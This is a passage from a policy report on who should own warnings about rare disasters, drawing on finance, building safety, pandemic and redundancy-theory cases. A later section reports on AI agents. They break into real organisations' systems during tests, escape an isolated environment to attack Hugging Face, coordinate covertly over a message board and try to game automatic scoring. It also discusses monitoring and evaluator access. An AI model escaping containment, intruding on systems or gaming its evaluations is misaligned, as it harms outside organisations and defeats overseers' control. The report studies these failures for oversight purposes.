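The European Board had little to do with Silicon Valley Bank, whose European business was tiny. By the end of 2025 the other two committees were moving towards lighter requirements. In December the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for banks' main capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the American Council would pay more attention to economic growth. These decisions may prove to be mistakes, but they don't show that ownership failed, because an owner is entitled to accept more risk.

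### A regulator for tall buildings

Five years after the Grenfell Tower fire, the Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator for England. Since October 2023, the regulator has been responsible for building control in residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Developers can no longer choose who checks these buildings, and they need the regulator's approval before work starts and again before residents move in. At Grenfell, the builders carried on while Exova's fire safety strategy was unfinished, which the new rules should prevent.

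The Act also requires the people who design, build and manage these blocks to report serious fire and structural dangers to the regulator, so someone who notices that a panel burns fiercely has a regulator to warn.

The regulator's first serious test was its workload. It was supposed to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many developers waited more than six months. Developers complained of too few staff and unclear guidance. The regulator replied that many applications did not show how the building would comply with the law. Both complaints may be fair, since builders had never had to prove compliance in advance and the regulator was still recruiting people to read their plans. The delays also held up the removal of dangerous cladding from existing blocks, because that work needed approval too. Longer checks may prevent bad repairs, but residents have to live with the old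 cladding in the meantime.

In 2025 the government appointed Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade, to lead the regulator's reform. In January 2026 it moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, and into a separate body under the housing ministry.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry asked for a single construction regulator. The UK government's formal reply, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), accepted this in principle, except that the regulator would not test and certify construction products or issue certificates of compliance. The government thought these roles would create a conflict of interest. This objection has some merit, because a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel would have a reason to play down reports that the panel burned. But separate bodies will have to tell one another about bad test results, and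 in 2002 BRE and the department did not pass such results to Trading Standards.

The government planned to consult on the regulator's design in 2025 and legislate later in the Parliament. It published a prospectus in December 2025. It has also moved fire policy from the Home Office to the housing ministry, so one secretary of state is now responsible for both fire and building safety.

For the checking step, the government made a less prominent promise to keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries since 2024 and report every quarter on its progress with those from Grenfell. A public record would make it more embarrassing to let a recommendation drop, as officials did with the select committee's 1999 proposal on cladding. However, the government itself decides what to write beside each entry.

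### Lead departments and the Covid-19 Inquiry

Britain names a lead department to plan for each major emergency on its list of national risks and to run the response. The health department had the lead for pandemics. Anyone with news of a dangerous virus knew which department to tell, and that department had doctors, scientists and a budget.

In October 2016, officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and drew 22 lessons from it. By June 2020 they had completed work on eight. A board led jointly by the health department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, was supposed to improve readiness. But from late 2018, preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away.

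The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its plans were mainly for influenza, and it had paid too little attention to preventing the spread of a disease. Officials had not thought through the consequences of closing schools or keeping healthy people at home. The lead department for pandemics was the health department, which had little power over schools, borders or wages, and other departments could regard a pandemic as the health department's responsibility. The report recommended ending the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. It also recommended a permanent independent body to test the government's plans and advise on them.

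In its reply in January 2025, the government agreed to strengthen the Cabinet Office's role in the largest emergencies, but it kept lead departments for individual risks and did not commit to the independent body. It had some reason to be cautious, because the Cabinet Office had helped to lead the readiness board and had been distracted along with everybody else. Moving the risk to the centre of government would not by itself have protected the work. In autumn 2025, the government held Pegasus, a pandemic exercise involving all four nations of the United Kingdom.

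### The White House pandemic office

The United States has repeatedly set up and dismantled a White House office for pandemics. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Obama's staff created a directorate for global health security. In 2018 President Trump's national security adviser merged it with the staff working on weapons of mass destruction. Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate, argued in 2020 that its loss had slowed the response to Covid-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged team, replied that the experts and their work had remained. The dispute is hard to settle, because a well-staffed office could have warned the president early and still failed to persuade him.

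In December 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute so that it would be harder to abolish. It opened the following summer under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired general. Its job was to advise the president and coordinate the agencies, which kept their own powers.

The White House office's first large test came in March 2024, when bird flu appeared in American dairy cattle. The agriculture department handled the cows, the Food and Drug Administration the milk, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention the infected people. In April the agriculture department ordered farmers to test milking cows before moving them to another state, but it did not begin national testing of milk until December. The department also promotes the dairy industry, which gave it a reason to avoid alarming customers. The White House office could urge the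 department to act faster but could not order the tests itself.

Congress could require the office to exist, but the president controlled its staffing. By mid-2025 the Trump administration had left it without a working staff. Gerald Parker, the White House biosecurity adviser whom many expected to lead the office, resigned in July.

The U.S. Code, which has a section on the NCTC, also gave another centre under the Director of National Intelligence the job of ensuring that the president received timely warnings about emerging foreign diseases. That centre could help a warning reach the president, but somebody else would have to act on it.

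### What the owners received and what they lacked

| Body | Duty to receive warnings | Authority to act | Means to act | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCTC | Nearly all intelligence on terrorism | Assigns tasks, but cannot direct operations | Too few analysts in 2009, and largely spared in the recent cuts | The Director, the president and Congress |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Threats to the whole financial system | Designates companies and makes recommendations | Relies heavily on its members' agencies | Congress |
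| Financial Policy Committee | Threats to the whole financial system | Orders on certain tools, recommendations on the rest | The Bank of England's staff | Parliament |
| European Systemic Risk Board | Threats to the EU's financial system | Warnings and recommendations only | A small secretariat at the European Central Bank | The European Parliament |
| Building Safety Regulator | Mandatory reports about tall blocks | Can refuse approval, but does not regulate products | Too few staff at first | Ministers and Parliament |
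| British health department, before Covid-19 | News of pandemics | Strong over health, weak over other departments | Lost staff to other work | Parliament |
| White House pandemic office | News of pandemics, through the agencies | Advice and coordination | No working staff by mid-2025 | The president and Congress |

All seven could receive warnings, and all had somebody to answer to. These are the easiest parts of ownership for a government to grant, because no existing department has to give anything up. Authority is harder to grant because it usually has to be taken from another body. The Building Safety Regulator and the Financial Policy Committee received the most authority, but even they could only advise outside their own fields, as the Committee found with pension funds. Means are the easiest part to take away later, because a government can remove staff without repealing a law or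 announcing that nobody owns the risk any more.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisor had all four parts of ownership and still acted too slowly. In 2009, the NCTC had the information and a clear legal role but had not made any of its staff responsible for following every lead. Creating a more powerful owner would probably have helped with the pension funds and the bird flu, but it would have done much less in these two cases.

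When disasters are rare, several years without one is weak evidence that these reforms worked. Suppose that without any reform a certain kind of disaster happens at random, on average once every 20 years. The chance of going 15 years without one is e^(−15/20), or about 47%. If a reform halves the danger, the chance rises to e^(−15/40), or about 69%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the reform had halved the danger or done nothing should, after 15 years without a disaster, put the chance that it had worked at 59%. It would take nearly 120 years without a disaster to reach 95%.

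Real cases are even harder to judge, because governments rarely change one thing at a time. After 2001 airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, after 2008 regulators made banks hold more capital, and in 2018 ministers banned combustible cladding on new tall blocks of flats in England. Any of these changes might explain a later period without a disaster, even if naming an owner had no effect. Failures can also happen without causing a disaster. Nobody on the flight to Detroit died, because the bomb did not explode, so judging the NCTC by the number of deaths would make its worst documented mistake look like a success.

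## Is one owner better than several?

Several of these reforms put one body in charge of a danger. The alternative is redundancy, giving the same task to more than one body so that one can catch what another misses.

Having a single owner avoids the trap in the volunteer's dilemma, because nobody can assume that another body has already acted. Gable and Meier (2013), in *Complementarity in Public Health Systems*, describe a similar trap for regulators, the "regulatory commons problem", in which agencies with overlapping powers each expect another to act. A company can exploit this to escape regulation altogether.

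With a single owner, a worried engineer also knows whom to ring, and if nothing happens, Parliament or the press knows whom to question. Herman Finer took this view in a dispute with Carl Friedrich in the early 1940s. According to *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, Finer thought that ministers could answer to a democracy only if the lines of command beneath them were clear. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) similarly argues that Congress can reward or punish an agency more easily when it knows which one was responsible.

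### Landau's airliner

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that government needed redundancy, though administrative reformers had usually treated duplication as waste. He opened his defence of it by describing an emergency landing. Something had gone wrong with the rudder of his plane, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this made it both reliable and adaptable.

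Suppose one body misses a warning with probability 0.3. If three such bodies look for it independently, and any of them can raise the alarm, the probability that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or just under 3 in 100.

Landau also argued that a new policy is an experiment, because managers seldom know in advance what will work, and that an experiment needs something to compare it with. If an organisation had only the minimum number of parts, he wrote, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). From 2005, officials in London could compare their guidance on cladding with Scotland's stricter guidance, but they kept the Class 0 standard.

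### Backups that fail together

The figure of 0.027 is correct only if the three bodies fail for unrelated reasons. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several aircraft and rockets whose backups failed together. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them and landed safely. The industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both received a number too large for them to handle. In another case, one maintenance team left the seals out of the oil lines on all three engines of an airliner.

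R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), the notes for a course on aircraft safety, tests the multiplication against service records. The electrical system of one airliner had three channels, each of which failed about 9.5 times in 10,000 flights. If the failures had been independent, all three would have failed together less than once in a billion flights. The real rate was several hundred times higher. But total failure was still more than a thousand times rarer than the failure of one channel, so the backups were well worth having.

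Government bodies may be less independent than generators, because their staff often have similar training and read the same reports. AIG's auditor and the rating agencies, for example, accepted the assumptions in the company's model. Suppose each of three bodies still misses 30% of warnings, but a third of those misses come from a misleading report that all three trust. All three would then miss a warning with probability of about 0.11, roughly four times the probability if their misses were independent. Adding a fourth body that trusts the same report would barely help, since the report alone accounts for 0.10.

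Engineers try to avoid this by building backups to different designs. Downer reports that in experiments, backups with different designs worked better than identical ones, but less well than truly independent ones would have.

### Guards who rely on one another

A person, unlike an engine, may slacken when there is a backup. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less safe. Norman (2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*. Extra safeguards may share a flaw with the existing ones. People may check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. And people who feel safer may take more risks, as drivers may go faster when they wear seat belts. Each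 new guard might also be working for the attackers.

Norman's example of careless checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it, and Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. He may be right, but the reviewers may have missed it because they worked from the same misleading drawings.

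If a body working alone misses a warning with probability 0.3, and relying on others raises that probability to m, then three such bodies all miss the warning with probability m³. This is higher than 0.3 only when m is above about 0.67. Three bodies would therefore do worse than one only if reliance made each of them more than twice as likely to miss a warning. If m rose to 0.5, the three together would miss 12.5% of warnings. With two bodies, the break-even point is about 0.55.

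The Houston study of scan alerts suggests, but does not establish, that reliance may sometimes be this strong. Alerts sent to two clinicians went without timely follow-up slightly more often than alerts sent to one. If the two clinicians acted independently, each must have failed to respond to nearly 30% of alerts, more than four times the rate for a clinician who received the alert alone.

Sagan illustrated the effect with a lone guard who is 75% effective. Each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards, each one's effectiveness is zero. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed how much the result depends on that assumption by trying milder ones, in which each added guard reduces everyone's remaining effectiveness by a fixed percentage. The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective.

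| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% of what remains | Each addition takes off 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the milder assumptions more plausible, because many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think effectiveness collapses at six. No public data existed on the real figures, so he suggested collecting some from mock attacks. He also noted that extra colleagues can make people more diligent. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. Officials may likewise find it easier to deliver an unwelcome warning when another agency agrees with them.

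Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a guard force in *How a System Backfires* and found that a shared flaw could make the force less secure as it grew, and that careless checking made this worse. Extra risk-taking alone did not make a growing force less secure, but it left the force more vulnerable to a shared flaw. Because the model was built mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, it tests whether they are consistent with each other and tells us little about how real guards behave.

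### What the agencies want

Agencies may also have aims of their own. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies may disagree with the leader about policy, and each can choose its policy or how hard to work.

In the model, redundancy helps when the agencies' aims are far from the leader's, but it helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants. The agencies may then leave the work to one another and together achieve less than one would alone. So appointing a second regulator could do harm if the first is already keen, and a government has more reason to want several if all of them would rather ignore a danger.

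Ting also finds that the leader may not need redundancy if she can take the task away from an agency. That threat requires someone with power over the agency and a way to tell when it has done badly. Both are hard to arrange for a rare disaster that crosses borders.

### Misses and false alarms

An extra safeguard can also create a new danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Four engines almost never all fail together, but there are more of them to explode. The chance of losing the plane is about 3.9% with four engines, compared with 2.8% with two.

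For a warning system, the corresponding danger is a false alarm. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both missed dangers and false alarms, and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An agency deciding on a launch can approve an unsafe flight or stop a safe one, and a structure that prevents one mistake may encourage the other.

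Suppose each body misses 30% of real dangers, raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, and errs independently of the others. The last two columns assume 1,000 reports, of which 10 describe a real danger.

| Who must agree before there is an alarm | Real dangers missed | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body working alone | 30% | 10% | 7 | 99 |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 27.1% | 10 | 268 |
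| Any two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% | 8 | 28 |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.1% | 3 | 1 |

If any one of the three bodies can raise the alarm, they catch nearly every danger but produce 268 false alarms, and the people who receive them may stop listening. In 1989, a pilot shut down the wrong engine before his airliner crashed near Kegworth, England. According to Downer, he ignored gauges that showed the mistake because they had a reputation for being unreliable. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses about two dangers in three. The railway company that closed a line only if both managers agreed used this kind of rule.

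Requiring two of the three bodies to agree does better on both counts than relying on a single body, but only if all three can see the evidence. If only one body knows about the leaning signal post, the other two will outvote it.

The sensible rule also depends on what action follows an alarm. A report from any one body should be enough to send a surveyor to look at a slope, since that costs little. Closing the railway for a month costs a great deal, so it may be reasonable to wait for a second opinion if there is time.

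### When the only owner fails

A single owner avoids these disputes, but its mistakes may go uncorrected. The course notes from R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe a flight crew who switched off every generator on their aircraft because a faulty meter showed the wrong frequency. The generators were separate, but they all shared that meter. Brian Martin's position at the British housing department was a similar weak point, since a warning he didn't pass on might reach no one else.

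A single owner is also easier to capture, because an industry that wants to be left alone has to win over only one agency. Gersen notes that capturing several costs more. The owner may also decline the job without any outside pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency maintained that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, in a dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 2007.

Other bodies may then withdraw, sometimes because the law requires them to. In 1979 an American appeals court ruled that the Secretary of the Interior alone was responsible for air quality on offshore oil rigs, because giving the Environmental Protection Agency authority as well would "impair or frustrate" the Secretary's. After a ruling like that, an agency that still has experts on the subject has little reason to pay them to keep monitoring it.

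### Many detectors, one answerer

A compromise is to let several bodies look for the danger and require one of them to answer warnings. Each body keeps its own staff and the right to send a warning. The one responsible for answering must reply to the sender by a deadline, saying what it will do or why it will do nothing. This preserves some of Landau's protection against missed warnings, and everyone still knows whom to ask.

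On the hillside, the geology office could measure movement in the slope, train drivers could report leaning posts, and the highways department could report blocked drains. One county engineer would have to respond to all three and have the power to stop the trains. Each group would use a different kind of evidence, much as some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* recommends similar variety in law enforcement, where private lawsuits can catch cases that public agencies miss.

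The engineer who answers the warnings is still a single point of failure. Suppose three independent detectors together miss 2.7% of warnings, and the engineer mishandles 10% of those that arrive. The arrangement then fails about 12% of the time, which is much better than one body that misses 30% and acts on the rest. But if the engineer mishandles more than about 28%, the arrangement does worse than that one body.

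False alarms make this more likely. In the example of 1,000 reports, three detectors send the engineer 278 alarms, compared with 106 from one body, so an office staffed to handle warnings from one body could soon fall behind. It might then meet its deadlines by sending standard letters that don't address the warnings.

The design also fails if the detectors all trust the same source or stop looking because they expect one another to report. A body that is held responsible for what it misses has a reason to keep looking, so the county would need to record who checked the slope and when, even when they found nothing.

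Whoever must answer a warning may also be responsible for the danger, or under pressure from the people who are. If the engineer had approved the railway's drainage, a report that it was failing would also be an accusation. Whoever detects the problem would then need someone else to warn, such as an inspector outside the county, and permission to do so when the engineer refuses to act or misses the deadline. The inspector would have to be a fallback, because if both routinely received warnings, each could leave the reply to the other.

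## How do warnings fall between AI developers, evaluators, cloud providers and deployers?

The firms behind a frontier AI system can each notice dangers that the others miss. The developer trains the model, an evaluator tests it, a cloud provider supplies the computers, and a deployer builds the model into a product. Some firms do more than one of these jobs. Google, for example, trains models and rents out computers.

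In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh called the limit of what each firm can see its "accountability horizon". A firm may know its own suppliers and customers but not the companies beyond them. The problem has grown since then because firms now use agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), which can harm organisations that have no connection with the firms running them.

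Suppose a hotel chain's booking assistant can't find a ferry timetable, so it starts guessing passwords on the ferry company's website. The ferry company sees hundreds of failed logins from a rented computer. The cloud provider sees a customer that pays its bills and uses a normal amount of computing, and the hotel chain sees bookings going through. The developer may have a record of the guesses among millions of other requests, but its contract with the hotel chain may restrict who can read it.

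The ferry company complains to the cloud provider, the only firm it can identify. The provider forwards the complaint to the hotel chain, which assumes the model is faulty and sends the developer a support request. The assistant is still guessing passwords after all three firms have received the warning.

The table gives the usual position of each party, though contracts vary and legal duties differ between countries.

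| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it usually has to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, its own tests and some use of the models it hosts | Training, tests and access to hosted models | Customers, under contract, and in some places a public authority |
| Evaluator | The models it tests and its own test environment | Its own tests | The developer, under contract |
| Cloud provider | Who is paying, how much computing they use and some network traffic | The customer's account | The customer, if someone breaches the provider's platform |
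| Deployer | Its product, its users and their complaints | Its product | Its customers, and privacy regulators if personal data leak |
| Affected outsider | Damage to its own systems | The intruder's access to those systems | Its own customers, and privacy regulators if personal data leak |

The outsider has no contract with the other four. Unless a law says otherwise, it depends on their goodwill to learn what happened.

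A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of its power to intervene. It publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can then run a copy. The developer can't see what people do with the copies or recall them. It can issue a warning and a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install the new version, and nobody has a full list of users to notify. If someone misuses a copy on rented computers, the cloud provider may be the only firm able to stop them.

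### One fault and four developers

Irregular, a company that tests models for several leading developers, runs some tests in which a model has to find hidden information by breaking into the systems of a fictional company. In May 2026 it ran such tests with internet access switched on by mistake, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations. In the incidents that OpenAI and Google described, the fictional company had the same name as a real one.

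Most runs stayed inside the simulation. CTech quotes Irregular's Nevo as saying that models sometimes mistook a real domain for part of the exercise only after hundreds of steps. That may help explain why about two months passed before Irregular told the developers.

OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July and on 4 August published an account that mentioned related incidents at other developers (OpenAI, 2026). By 7 August the incidents at Anthropic and Meta were public too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that the developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. On 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' incidents came from the same issue. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven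 weeks apart* (2026) argues that the separate announcements made one supplier's mistake look like four developers losing control of their models.

Irregular was clearly responsible for part of the fault. It ran the test environment and could disable the tests and repair the settings, as it eventually did. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, it acknowledged that it had "unintentionally" made internet access available.

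Responsibility for the rest is less clear. An unnamed source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run (Sabin, 2026, *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*). The developers had supplied powerful models for hacking exercises, in OpenAI's case with some safeguards reduced, and could have asked for proof that the environment was closed. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with evaluators on isolation, monitoring and incident reporting.

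Irregular was also the only party that could see all four cases from the start, but its customers were the developers, and nobody was responsible for publishing an account of all four. Each developer could honestly describe its own incident and leave it to someone else to explain the common cause.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, offers a rough comparison. AISI began the test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

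AISI counted 19 events, two of which involved OpenAI's model. In one of those two, the model used a login credential that the other developer's model had left in public. Neither developer could easily have discovered this from its own records, but the evaluator was testing both models.

AISI knew its models were online, so it had more reason than Irregular to watch for trouble. Still, its three days suggest that an evaluator can detect such behaviour quickly if it monitors for it. The two months before Irregular's private notice may have mattered more than the seven weeks of public announcements, because AISI had already stopped its own test by the time OpenAI heard from Irregular. A warning in June might have prompted AISI to tell the models more clearly how they could use the internet. AISI named the lack of such instructions as a possible cause.

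### What OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had contained an intrusion into its systems by an AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were affected.

The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. They had escaped from an isolated environment, where the company was testing how well its models could hack, and broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

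Each company had only part of the explanation. Hugging Face could see the damage and stop it, but only OpenAI had the agents' full records. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models before the two security teams connected. One advantage of such models is that no developer can withdraw them, so a victim can keep using them whoever turns out to be responsible.

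OpenAI had also received earlier signs, according to its technical report on the incident. By 26 May, agents were leaving one another messages on an internal service meant to supply them with software, and some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team observed both at about that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the service as a message board during a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

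The service crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. On 6 July they reported the weakness to JFrog, the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July by a different route.

A warning therefore reached an outside supplier within a day or so, while the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The responders had dealt with a faulty piece of software, but nobody had combined their findings with what the other team saw in May and asked whether the agents themselves were the danger. OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and that expertise on it was spread across several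 teams.

OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have led to a quicker response. Hindsight is a fair defence for the isolated messages in May but a weaker one for late June, when responders had already identified the message board and had the option of stopping the test.

### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board during the attack and in the days before it. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

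OpenAI first said, in July, that the models were after the test's solutions. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers would not have removed the motive METR described.

The investigation could not determine whether OpenAI's staff had handled earlier warnings well, because its scope excluded the incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and the company's planned remedies. The account of who saw what in May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI, though much of it is unflattering to the company, which makes it more credible.

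OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote that, apart from the places it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its findings. This pressure will probably persist as long as investigators need an invitation.

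OpenAI has since promised to define which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who may decide to pause a test or notify an affected company. That would give such warnings an owner inside the firm. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a scheme for disclosing cases in which models act against their developer's intentions, with six reports from the previous six months. The scheme is voluntary, so the developer still decides whether outsiders hear about an incident. According to The Decoder, METR had already proposed that all AI companies keep systematic logs of these incidents and investigate the worst ones more deeply.

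### What a cloud provider can check

The attack on Hugging Face also passed through a cloud provider, Modal. OpenAI's agents broke into an application that a Modal customer had put online and used it to relay their activity. Modal confirmed that nobody had compromised its platform. A provider can therefore keep its own systems secure while an intruder uses a customer's software to attack someone else.

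Checking customers' identities would have helped little. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain powerful models. OpenAI is a well-known American company, and its staff did not intend the attack. Identity checks are better suited to a customer who uses a false name, perhaps to run an open-weight model that its developer can no longer control.

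To catch the agents, Modal would have had to look at what its customer's application was doing. Businesses rent computers partly on the understanding that the provider will not read their data, so a provider that monitored everyone closely would intrude on customers' privacy and lose business. A less intrusive approach would be to let victims report attacks to staff who could suspend an account while someone investigated. In the booking example, the provider would stop the assistant before asking the hotel chain for an explanation.

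### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working inside a developer might notice the kind of signs that OpenAI's staff failed to connect. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR's staff what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators would instead see the material and publish their conclusions.

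Six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

Those removals were extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

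Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing a faster way to build powerful models could add to the danger under study. But an official deciding whether to act on METR's conclusions can't check them against the missing evidence. If someone in government had a right to see the full version, they could check the conclusions without giving anything to competitors.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. The company announced its first pilots, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The terms differ. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, including when OpenAI uses the models internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the organisation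 may publicly explain the limits of its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower access, which it says is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and describe its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other evaluators.

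Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an internal model drove most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, its full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could press the company to act, but neither the public nor the next company at risk would learn of the danger from Transluce's report.

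Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access to OpenAI was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, Apollo Research's terms require the assessors to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

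### Three dismissals

Those rules on conversations followed a dispute about what staff may tell an evaluator. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

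The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reason to control how staff share secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in, and an employee can break such a rule while trying to pass on a warning. But colleagues who are unsure what the rule allows may decide that saying nothing is safer. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the dismissals made it riskier to be the one who speaks up.

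A written rule on what staff may discuss with evaluators would reduce that uncertainty. It would help most if it also covered employees who have not been approved in advance and do not want a manager to know about the conversation. Apollo Research's terms give those employees no private route, because the assessors must bring in the company first.

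## What happened when AI companies told governments about incidents in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had to tell a government that their models had done unauthorised things on official websites. The Australian case is the best documented. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline, so readers can trace the warning from person to person, much as the 9/11 Commission traced the CIA's cables.

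### The Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and a public website with statistics on Medicare spending. In June, OpenAI's researchers asked an AI agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent used an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

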